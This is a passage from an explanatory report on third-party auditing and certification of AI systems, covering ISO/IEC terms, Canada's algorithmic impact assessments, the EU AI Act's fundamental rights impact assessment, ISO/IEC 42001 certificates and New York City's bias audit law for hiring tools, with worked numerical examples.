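# Third-Party Auditing and Certification of AI Systems, and Whether Standards Should Precede Binding Rules

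## What is a third-party audit of an AI system, and what is it checked against?

A third-party audit of an AI system is a check by a body independent of both the system's maker and its user. The auditor may examine the system itself, the maker's written study of whom the system could harm, or how the maker runs its organisation. The auditor then reports whether what it examined meets certain requirements. Outside bodies already check company accounts, children's toys and organic food this way. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or food supply chains, and call the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors "nascent".

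Lawmakers have started to require some kind of audit or assessment of algorithms. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists seven such laws, directives and bills, though in several of them the organisation under scrutiny carries out the assessment itself. There are two disputes about these measures. One is whether outside audits find real faults and whether anyone then fixes them. The other is whether agreed technical standards must exist before a law binds anyone, or whether the legal duty can come first and the standards follow.

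AI auditing began with outsiders who had no permission from the companies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed testing internet platforms with a method from social science. Economists at the US housing department had developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination, and later researchers used it to study hiring by sending employers equivalent résumés under different names and comparing the replies. Some similar work on algorithms already existed. The lecture slides in Penn HCI's *AI Auditing* credit Latanya Sweeney with finding, in 2013, that Google advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names than for white ones. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, then adapted auditing for use inside companies. Their paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure named SMACTR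 for a company's own staff to audit a system before launch, because outside auditors tend to arrive after the harm and see only the system's outputs. Two papers from 2022 returned to outside audits. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, surveyed 152 people in and around the field and recommended that the law require independent audits against clearly defined standards. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, warned that audits alone would probably not hold anyone to account without carefully designed institutions around them, including rules for who picks and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues have since extended the proposal for outside audits to the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

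### The vocabulary, and who counts as a third party

The reference text for these terms is *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published jointly by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Its broadest term, conformity assessment, covers any demonstration that something meets stated requirements, whoever does the demonstrating. An audit is one way to do this, in which the auditor obtains information and evaluates it objectively against requirements set beforehand. A maker's formal statement that its product meets the requirements is a declaration, and the same statement from a third party is a certification. Accreditation is a third party's statement that the certifier is competent and impartial.

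An impact assessment is looser than an audit. It is a documented study of whom a system may affect, how, and what the organisation will do about it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by their outcomes. An audit needs a determinate outcome, such as pass or fail, so that other people can act on it, while an impact assessment may produce only a ranked list of risks. Canada's federal government requires an impact assessment before a department puts an automated decision system into production. The department fills in the form itself, which by Cen and Alur's count had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

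ISO/IEC defines the first party as the provider of the thing being assessed, the second party as someone with a user's interest in it, and a third party as someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest. The distinction depends on control, so a consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its direction is still doing a first-party check. A firm that the provider pays but does not control can qualify as a third party, although the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in a training slide that such firms do have a financial interest in the assessment.

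AI researchers often define third parties differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* counts any contractor of the company as a second party and only people who have no contract with it as third parties. Cen and Alur call the hired firm an "external" auditor and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the company did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* is closer to the ISO/IEC sense, and adds that investigations by journalists and academics are not conventionally audits. Classifications of government also vary. ISO/IEC place regulators who act for consumers among the second parties, *Outsider Oversight* gives a drug regulator's review of a medical AI tool as an example of a third-party audit, and NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* treats government as a fourth category.

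This has already caused a public dispute. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, audited the candidate-screening company pymetrics under contract, and the company marketed the result as a third-party audit. Many members of the research community whose conference published the paper objected in an open letter, because pymetrics had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the funding alone would not disqualify the audit as third-party, but the employees' co-authorship comes much closer to doing so. Lam and colleagues go further than ISO/IEC by requiring that the auditor either have no contract with the company or be paid under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Certification bodies use the ISO/IEC definition, which IEC (2025) expressly adopts in its rules for certifying how organisations manage AI.

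European Union law defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised standards body, "with which compliance is not compulsory". A binding rule is a legal duty that carries punishment or liability if breached. A statute or contract can make a voluntary standard compulsory.

### One hiring tool, from criteria to consequence

Merrow, an invented company, sells software that scores job applicants. A supermarket chain uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Over a year, 400 women and 600 men apply, and the software passes 60 of the women (15%) and 120 of the men (20%). The NIST slides reduce an assessment to questions that anyone at the supermarket might ask: how should the product perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and will it still do so next week?

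The criteria must be set before the audit, whether by a legislature, a standards body, the supermarket in its purchase contract, or Merrow in its own published promises. "Treats women fairly" is too vague. Lam and colleagues want criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. For example, the criterion could be that women's selection rate must be at least 80% of men's. Merrow's figure is 15 divided by 20, or 75%, so it falls short.

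The auditor may have produced that figure by running the software and counting, which Lam and colleagues call direct assessment. Or Merrow's staff may have done the counting and the auditor examined their tests, records and procedures, which is indirect verification. Lam and colleagues base their own procedure on indirect verification. It is efficient where the company already has an internal audit team, and they argue that auditors who run the tests themselves lack critical distance from the results, though they accept that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. All of them list the audit firm BABL AI as an affiliation. Their argument about distance seems weak, because an auditor who only reads Merrow's files depends on Merrow for what is in them. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor should at least be able to feed the system inputs of the auditor's own choosing and see what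 comes out ("black-box access"), because evidence obtained that way definitely comes from the system under audit.

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), distinguishes testing and inspection from attestation, the formal statement that a product meets its requirements. A laboratory can report a result of 75%, but the certification body reviews the report, reaches a decision, and issues or refuses the certificate. A certificate gives only assurance; ISO/IEC note that it carries no legal guarantee of its own.

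The supermarket has reason to trust the certifier if an accreditation body has assessed the certifier's competence and impartiality against another set of written requirements. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the accreditation body declares its own compliance, and other accreditation bodies may review it. These checks exist so that nobody has to rely on Merrow's word, but they still rely on the accreditation body's word about itself. A public authority can take the top place instead. In US financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to revoke accreditation.

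If Merrow fails the audit, the certifier refuses the certificate, or suspends or withdraws one that Merrow already holds. Any further consequence depends on arrangements outside the audit, such as a contract that lets the supermarket cancel, a law with fines, or a duty to publish the result. For children's products in the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission combines compulsory third-party testing with civil and criminal penalties and a recall system, as Carnahan and Phelps describe. Without such arrangements, a company can withhold a bad result or make it look better than it is. HireVue, a real vendor of candidate-screening software, drew criticism for misrepresenting an audit by the consultancy ORCAA and for putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement, as *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts.

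Suppose Merrow repairs the software and passes. The result immediately starts to become less reliable, because Merrow will keep changing the model and next year's applicants will differ from this year's. Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Certifiers therefore repeat some of the checks at intervals, a practice called surveillance. Intervals that suit a kettle may be far too long for a model updated every month.

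### Three things called "standards"

In Merrow's case, people call three separate documents a standard. Carnahan and Phelps note that a standard can describe the product, the method of assessing it, or how a certification programme should operate.

The 80% line is a requirement for the system. Such requirements can specify how a system performs or how it is designed. In Carnahan and Phelps's example of a water pipe, a performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the manufacturer choose the material, while a design standard requires copper of a given gauge. They prefer performance standards where possible because these leave room for invention. A design standard for Merrow might forbid the software to read applicants' names. A requirement can also apply to the organisation, as ISO/IEC 42001 does to the way a company manages AI.

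Even with an agreed 80% line, whether Merrow passes depends on how the test treats chance. If the software's true long-run ratio were exactly 80%, the observed ratio would still come out at 75% or lower in roughly one year in three with this many applicants. Merrow fails if the test simply divides one rate by the other. It passes if the test presumes compliance until chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and fails again if it must prove that its ratio is above the line. The data and the requirement are the same in all three cases. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a statistical hypothesis test in which the starting hypothesis works like a legal presumption and determines who carries the burden of proof. Someone has to choose that hypothesis, and the choice belongs in a standard for testing.

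A third set of rules covers the auditors themselves. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier could meet all of these requirements without knowing how many women Merrow's software passes.

Any of these can exist without the others. AI principles are a familiar example of requirements without methods. Raji, Smart and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 initiatives that had issued principles when the industry had no proven way to put them into practice. Facial recognition had a test method but no requirement to compare results between demographic groups. NIST regularly tested commercial products but did not make that comparison until 2019, after an outside audit named Gender Shades. *Outsider Oversight* relates that NIST therefore missed for years that Asian and African American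 people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Rules for auditors can also exist on their own. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of products in general, including products for which nobody has written any criteria.

"Standards first" can therefore mean three proposals, some more persuasive than others. The first is that the law should wait until experts agree on what a hiring tool must achieve. But how large a gap between women and men a society will tolerate is partly a political question, on which engineers have no special authority. The second is to wait for an agreed way to measure the gap, which is easier to defend because a company that cannot tell whether it complies has a fair complaint. The third is to wait until there are enough competent auditors, which could take a long time because firms have little reason to train people for audits that nobody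 has to buy.

When the European Union (2026) postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, the amending regulation cited delays in preparing the standards that would show providers how to comply, and in setting up national governance and conformity assessment. Finishing the standards would not by itself have supplied the missing institutions able to judge compliance.

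## How can an outside body audit or certify an AI impact assessment?

The organisation that builds or uses an AI system usually writes the system's impact assessment. An outside body can check whether the organisation carried out the assessment, whether the statements in it are true, and whether the system is acceptable. Each check needs different evidence. Existing schemes are much better at establishing that the document exists than at judging whether the system is acceptable.

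Two sets of public rules illustrate what an AI impact assessment contains and who looks at it afterwards. Canada's rules have bound federal departments since 2020, and the European Union's will bind public bodies and some companies from December 2027.

### Canada's questionnaire, score and peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal rule that the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, imposes on federal departments, so it does not apply to private companies. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts about 97 federal institutions as departments, though a few, such as the tax agency, are exempt under their own statutes. The directive covers any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, if the department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020 or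 has significantly modified it since. This includes a tool that recommends which benefit applications to refuse, even when an officer makes the final decision, but not a program that only checks whether an applicant has reached a statutory age, because that replaces no human judgement. The government last amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

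The online questionnaire that departments must complete before launching a system has grown since Cen and Alur counted its questions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The risk questions include whether the system will keep learning in use, how it uses protected characteristics, and how long a decision's effects last. The mitigation questions cover whom the department consulted, whether it keeps an audit trail, and how people can challenge a decision.

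The risk answers can add up to 169 points, and the system's percentage of that maximum puts it in one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. The mitigation answers can add up to 77 points, but they affect the result only if a department reaches 80% of that maximum, in which case it deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system has 96 risk points, which is 57% of the maximum and makes it Level III, high impact. With 61 mitigation points (79%), it stays there. With 62 (81%), its risk score falls to 81.6, or 48%, and the system drops to Level II, moderate impact, which can change the safeguards the department must adopt.

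Some of the scoring rules are hard to defend. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but it makes a system look safer when the department cannot answer a risk question. Adding up the points can also dilute a severe harm. A system with the maximum score for its impact on people and no points in any other risk area would have 52 points, or 31%, and count as moderate. Real systems are unlikely to score that way, but a system whose risks are concentrated in one area could still be placed a level too low.

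*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives EU-funded researchers another way to record risk, though its advice has no legal force. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. A low risk to privacy therefore cannot offset a high risk of discrimination. However, the method does not produce a single overall risk level that a department could use to determine its duties.

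In Canada, the impact level determines, among other things, how many experts must review the system and how much humans must be involved in its decisions. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human had to make the final decision at the two highest levels, and a Level IV system needed the approval of the Treasury Board itself. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch. They must publish the later version on the government's open-data portal and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

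From Level II upwards, outside experts must also review the assessment. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at Levels II and III, and at least two experts and two independent reports at Level IV. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant work experience, and may come from universities, civil society, companies or other parts of government. The department chooses them and decides whether their conflicts of interest are manageable. The guide's examples of possible conflicts include earlier work on the system and payment for the review. It also recommends caution when two departments review each other's systems, because they may look biased.

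The reviewer first compares the questionnaire answers with the department's documents, because a wrong answer may have produced the wrong impact level. If the two do not match, the review stops until the department has dealt with the discrepancy. The reviewer then examines the data, the model, fairness, privacy, security and the appeals process. Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", but they can do this work "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a department could receive a favourable review from someone who has never run its system.

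The reviewer's report is expert advice rather than certification, because the department can launch the system without the reviewer's approval. The report goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, and the department may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons. Before launch, the department must publish the report, or a plain-language summary if security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full disclosure.

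The Treasury Board's secretariat oversees compliance, and the board can respond to breaches with the measures that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows. Outsiders may be able to spot a system with no assessment by checking the government's public AI register. The first version of the register drew on access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions as well as published assessments. A system listed there without a published assessment is worth asking about, although many government uses of AI fall outside the directive.

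### The European Union's assessment and its route to the regulator

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some "deployers" of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that use them, to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment". This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The supermarket that buys Merrow's hiring software is also exempt. Hiring tools count as high-risk, but the supermarket is a private company that provides no public service.

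The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the article's current text. The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often. It must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the system's provider. This saves work, but an assessment that a software company wrote with one city's residents in mind could be a poor guide to the risks in another city.

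The duty is law but does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the systems that Article 27 covers. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026.

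It also made the assessment easier to write. A deployer may now refer to the data protection impact assessment it has already carried out under EU privacy law, or copy in the relevant parts. The EU's AI Office must supply a questionnaire template, and the European Commission invites comments on a draft (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

Once the duty applies, a deployer will have to send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, using the completed template. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database. Article 27 does not require an outside expert to review the assessment, or the regulator to approve it before the deployer starts using the system. Other public bodies, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority when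 they need them for their own work, and the authority must request them from the deployer if necessary. This access may turn out to be a strong check, but it depends on one of these bodies having a reason to request the documents.

The European duty therefore covers banks and insurers that a Canadian-style directive would not cover. But Canada requires more outside scrutiny before launch, at least on paper.

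### How a complete assessment can be false

*Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises an interview study of high-risk AI by the EU's rights agency, which covered public benefits among other areas. In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses a program to choose which housing-benefit applications to investigate, and an investigation delays payment by six weeks. In its impact assessment, the office states that the program wrongly flags 6% of eligible applicants, that it treats disabled and non-disabled applicants alike, and that a caseworker reviews every flag. The office fills in every field of the form, publishes the document and notifies the regulator.

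An auditor who only has to confirm that the office did the assessment needs the document, the list of required fields, and proof of the publication and notification dates. The auditor should also check that the assessment covers the version of the program the office now uses. The office passes this audit, which requires neither access to the program nor much knowledge of AI.

The auditor needs the office's records to check whether its statements are true. Suppose there were 36,000 eligible applicants last year, 9,000 of them disabled and 27,000 not, and the program wrongly flagged 1,080 people in each group. The office's figure of 6% is correct, since 2,160 is 6% of 36,000. But the program wrongly flagged 12% of the disabled applicants and 4% of the others, so the statement about equal treatment is false. The auditor might also find from the computer logs that caseworkers spent 40 seconds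 on a typical flag and almost never removed one. The office's statement that a caseworker reviews every flag would then be literally true but misleading.

The office knows which flagged applicants were eligible because it investigated them. It paid the rest without investigating, and some of them may not have been entitled to the money. To measure the error rate properly, the auditor would have to investigate a random sample of applications that the program did not flag. The auditor should also talk to applicants and read their complaints, because the office's documents will not mention harms the office never thought of. If a private company supplied the program, its contract must allow testing. The 2023 Canadian text required departments to keep the right to test proprietary systems and to let outside parties audit them.

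Some statements in an impact assessment are forecasts, such as the office's expectation that appeals will take two weeks. Before launch, an auditor can examine the reasons for a forecast but cannot check it against results. This limits what any pre-launch review can establish, including Canada's, and is a good reason to repeat the audit once there are real decisions to examine.

Suppose the office corrects the document and publishes the 12% and 4% rates. The assessment is now complete and true, but disabled applicants are still three times as likely to suffer a wrongful delay. Whether that is acceptable depends on discrimination law, how many people the previous manual process delayed, and whether a fairer method could catch the same number of ineligible claims. An auditor can gather evidence on all of these, but somebody else has to set the limit, as with Merrow's 80% line.

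Canada's peer reviewers are supposed to check whether the assessment is accurate and comment on fairness, while officials decide whether the system is acceptable. Article 27 by itself guarantees only that a regulator receives a completed form, and the regulator may or may not investigate further.

### The criterion audit, step by step

Lam and colleagues propose a criterion audit, which they define as an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a standard. The criteria must be public, and the system must satisfy all of them to pass.

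For the benefits office, the criteria might be these:

- **A.** The office published the assessment before it began to use the program.
- **B.** The published rates of wrongful flags, for disabled and for non-disabled applicants, are within half a percentage point of the rates in the office's records.
- **C.** Neither group's rate is more than one and a half times the other's.

The ministry chose the limit in criterion C, so the auditor does not have to.

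The auditor first interviews staff or sends them a questionnaire to learn what the program does and how the office uses it. The office then submits documents for each criterion. The auditor forms a provisional view and asks for more where the documents are insufficient.

The next step is verification, for which Lam and colleagues suggest inspecting official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. Here the auditor could catch a wrong figure in the assessment by watching an analyst recompute the two rates from the case records. This check would miss records altered beforehand, so a careful auditor would also want to extract a sample directly from the live system.

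The auditor then judges each criterion. The office meets A because the publication date precedes the first use. It fails B because it reported equal treatment, but the records show 12% and 4%. It fails C because 12% is three times 4%. Either failure alone would have been enough for a negative overall opinion. The office may check the draft report for factual errors before the auditor publishes the judgement on each criterion, the final outcome and a formal opinion.

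Lam and colleagues add a last step they call certification, which produces a statement of the result whether the system passed or failed. An ISO/IEC certificate, by contrast, is only for a system that passes.

If the office corrects its published figures, it meets B but still fails C. If the ministry had never written C, the office would then pass, even though the same program would still delay the same people. Lam and colleagues accept that their method depends on the underlying rules in this way. They warn that an audit may lack the force to change anything if a legal requirement is too broad, and can become a box-ticking exercise if the requirement is too restrictive.

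Lam and colleagues tried their method on hiring tools, writing fourteen criteria to fit New York City's bias audit law. Eight concern the company's analysis of selection rates, three concern who in the company answers for the risk of bias, and three concern the company's own risk assessment. None sets a minimum impact ratio. The risk assessment criteria come closest to an audit of an impact assessment. They require the company to identify "relevant" risks and evaluate them in an "appropriate" way, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about what counts as relevant or appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's demand for criteria that allow an unambiguous opinion, though it may be unavoidable when auditors are judging the quality of someone else's reasoning.

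Auditors may also lack the evidence they need. Financial auditors can issue four standard types of opinion, including a disclaimer, which explains why they cannot reach a view. Lam and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no accepted equivalent. Suppose the benefits office had never recorded which applicants were disabled. A "fail" would suggest discrimination that the auditor had not found, and a "pass" would be worse. A disclaimer would be honest, and the ministry would learn from it that the office needs to collect better data.

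All of this relies on auditors with good judgement. Lam and colleagues want standardised training and accreditation for auditors, who they say now learn mostly on the job. They also concede that a company could study their published criteria and game them, though they do not expect this to be an immediate problem.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Certification bodies already offer a certificate that relates to impact assessments, but they certify the organisation rather than the assessment itself. The relevant standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023), sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for handling AI.

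To obtain a certificate, the organisation must have a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. The process must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The organisation must document the results, consider them in its risk assessment, and repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes significant changes. An annex to the standard lists further controls, including some on impact assessment, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

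The standard requires the organisation to set its own criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks. If the benefits office held such a certificate, it could in principle have decided that a threefold difference was tolerable, recorded the decision and followed its own procedure. The certifier could object if the office had ignored its legal obligations or skipped part of the process, but it would have no numerical limit of its own to apply.

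ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on AI impact assessments. It covers when to carry one out, who should approve it, and how to recognise sensitive uses that need closer scrutiny. It also describes what to record about the data, the model, the setting, the people affected, and the likely benefits, harms, failures and misuse. This guidance is much more detailed than the corresponding part of ISO/IEC 42001, and it would help an auditor to spot a superficial assessment. But it contains only recommendations, so an organisation cannot be certified against it, and can obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following it.

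The audit follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, and has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the organisation's documents, confirm the scope of the certificate and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage two. In stage two, they check whether people follow the procedures, using interviews, observation and samples of records. At a company that makes benefits software, the auditors might read the written procedure for impact assessments in stage one. In stage two, they might pick five products and ask for each one's assessment, the name of the person who approved it, and evidence that the company made the promised improvements.

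If an assessment is missing, the auditors record a nonconformity. If it is major, the company has to correct it and the certifier has to verify the correction before issuing a certificate. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

A certificate lasts up to three years. The certifier returns at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which need not cover the whole management system. It carries out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. A certifier that visits annually cannot check every new version of a model, but it can check whether the company has a sound procedure for approving changes and followed it during the past year.

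ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. A certifier must be able to show that its auditors understand AI systems and their risks as well as auditing technique, so a firm with experience only in information security cannot simply reassign its staff. The general conflict-of-interest rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 also apply, and they forbid a certifier to sell consultancy on management systems. A certifier that has done a company's internal audits should wait at least two years before certifying it, and so should an individual auditor who has consulted for the company. The client still pays the certifier, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes as a potential threat to impartiality.

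These rules make it more likely that a competent person with no other business ties to the company examined its procedures. They do not require that person to run any of the company's AI systems.

### Certifying the organisation and certifying the product

Suppose the benefits office is choosing between two suppliers, and one has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is some evidence that the supplier thinks about impacts in an organised way and keeps records, but not that the program treats disabled applicants fairly or that anyone outside the company has recalculated its error rates. The auditors may not have sampled this program, or it may be outside the certificate's scope, since a company can seek certification for one division or a few services.

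The supplier's certificate also does not cover the office. Part of the harm comes from the office's own decisions, such as withholding payment for six weeks while it investigates, and even a supplier with an excellent management system might know nothing about them.

To prevent this confusion, the general certification rules prohibit a certified company from putting the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or using the mark in any other way that could imply that the product itself conforms. Buyers can still misread an announcement that a company "is certified", especially when it appears on the same web page as the software.

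Under ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for certifiers of products, a product certifier would evaluate a defined version of the program against stated requirements, such as the limit in criterion C, and certify that version if it passed. The certificate would be far more useful to the office, though it could go out of date as quickly as Merrow's audit result. The certifier would need test data resembling the office's own applicants, which a supplier with customers in many cities may find hard to provide.

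A certifier could combine the two approaches by testing each major release and auditing how the supplier decides that smaller updates need no new test. European conformity assessment by an outside body is somewhat similar, since the assessor examines both the maker's quality management and the system's technical documentation.

Several large AI suppliers have chosen the management-system certificate. Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that it had obtained one for four of its services, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Such announcements identify some of the organisations that succeeded, but do not show how many tried and failed or what the auditors found.

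No published study seems to have compared the AI systems of certified organisations with those of uncertified ones. ISO/IEC 42001 is less than three years old, so hardly any certificate can have run its full term. A simple comparison would also be hard to interpret, because the organisations that apply for certification may have been better managed to begin with. A more informative study would follow the same organisations before and after certification, alongside similar ones that never applied, and count results that the certifier does not control, such as wrongful delays and successful appeals at a benefits office.

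## What did New York City's bias audit law achieve?

Researchers know more about New York City's law on hiring software than about ISO/IEC 42001 certificates because the law requires employers to publish their audit results. The law, Local Law 144, was the first anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers have published several dozen audit reports, and about half of the audits in them show at least one gap between groups that US officials would normally treat as a warning sign of discrimination. But few employers have published a report, the city did little to enforce the law in its first two years, and nobody knows whether hiring has become fairer.

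### What employers have to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants for a job or employees for promotion. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency in charge of it, issued its detailed rule in April 2023 after two rounds of public comment and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

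*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official answers to common questions, explains which hiring the law covers. The job must be at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law does not cover an employer that only searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not applied for a job.

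The tool's output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rule, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose the supermarket chain that uses Merrow's software gives Merrow's score half the weight, more than any other factor, when it chooses whom to interview. The law applies to that chain, but not to a rival that gives the same software's score 40% of the weight and a manager's opinion 45%, even if the software treats women in exactly the same way at both chains.

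An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The employer is legally responsible for complying even when it rents the software, but a vendor may commission one audit for all its customers to use.

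Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group. At least ten business days beforehand, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process. The department's rule lets the employer refuse such a request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires an alternative, although the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says applicants have a right to "opt out".

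The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, but notes that the law is unclear on whether violations accumulate per system, applicant or job advertisement.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if its published audit results seem to show discrimination. The department confirms in its official answers that the law does not require the employer to take any specific action in response, though other city, state and federal anti-discrimination laws still apply.

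### How the impact ratio works

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the rates are 50% and 42%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.42 divided by 0.50, or 0.84.

Employers usually compare such a figure with 0.8. Under a federal guideline known as the four-fifths rule, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. Neither a ratio of 0.84 nor one of 0.78 settles whether an employer has broken the law.

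New York's auditors must calculate ratios for two sex categories, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the fourteen combinations of the two. The law does not require figures on age or disability. A full audit contains 23 ratios, some for very small groups. In the city's own example of an audit, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more successful applicant would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group with less than 2% of the data, but must then justify the omission and publish the group's numbers.

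When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 are men and 5 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The law does not require anyone to calculate that second ratio.

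In the city's example of this type of audit, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Local Law 144 would allow an employer to post these results and keep using the tool.

### What missing data does to the ratio

Many applicants do not state their sex or race, so the auditor leaves them out of the calculation and publishes only their number. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women, 40 people of unknown sex applied and 10 of them advanced. The published ratio would still be 0.84, but the true ratio would depend on the sex of those 40 people.

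| The 40 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rule requires | 42% | 50% | 0.84 |
| All women | 37% | 50% | 0.74 |
| All men | 42% | 43% | 0.98 |
| 10 men who advanced and 30 women who did not | 32% | 55% | 0.59 |

A reader of the published summary would know even less, because the rule does not require the auditor to state how many of the unknown applicants advanced. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated a range for each group. They added all the unknown applicants to the group, kept the other groups' rates fixed, and assumed first that none of the unknown applicants advanced and then that all did. In this example, the women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.17.

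When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still too high for a published ratio of 0.85 to be reassuring.

Employers could fill some of the gaps in demographic data by estimating applicants' race or sex from their names, but the department forbids auditors to use such estimates. The ban avoids errors from wrong guesses but leaves serious gaps in the data. The department could have kept the ban and required auditors to publish the range of results that the missing data allow. Auditors would need no new data for this if they already knew how many applicants of unknown race or sex advanced.

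### Why a missing audit proves nothing

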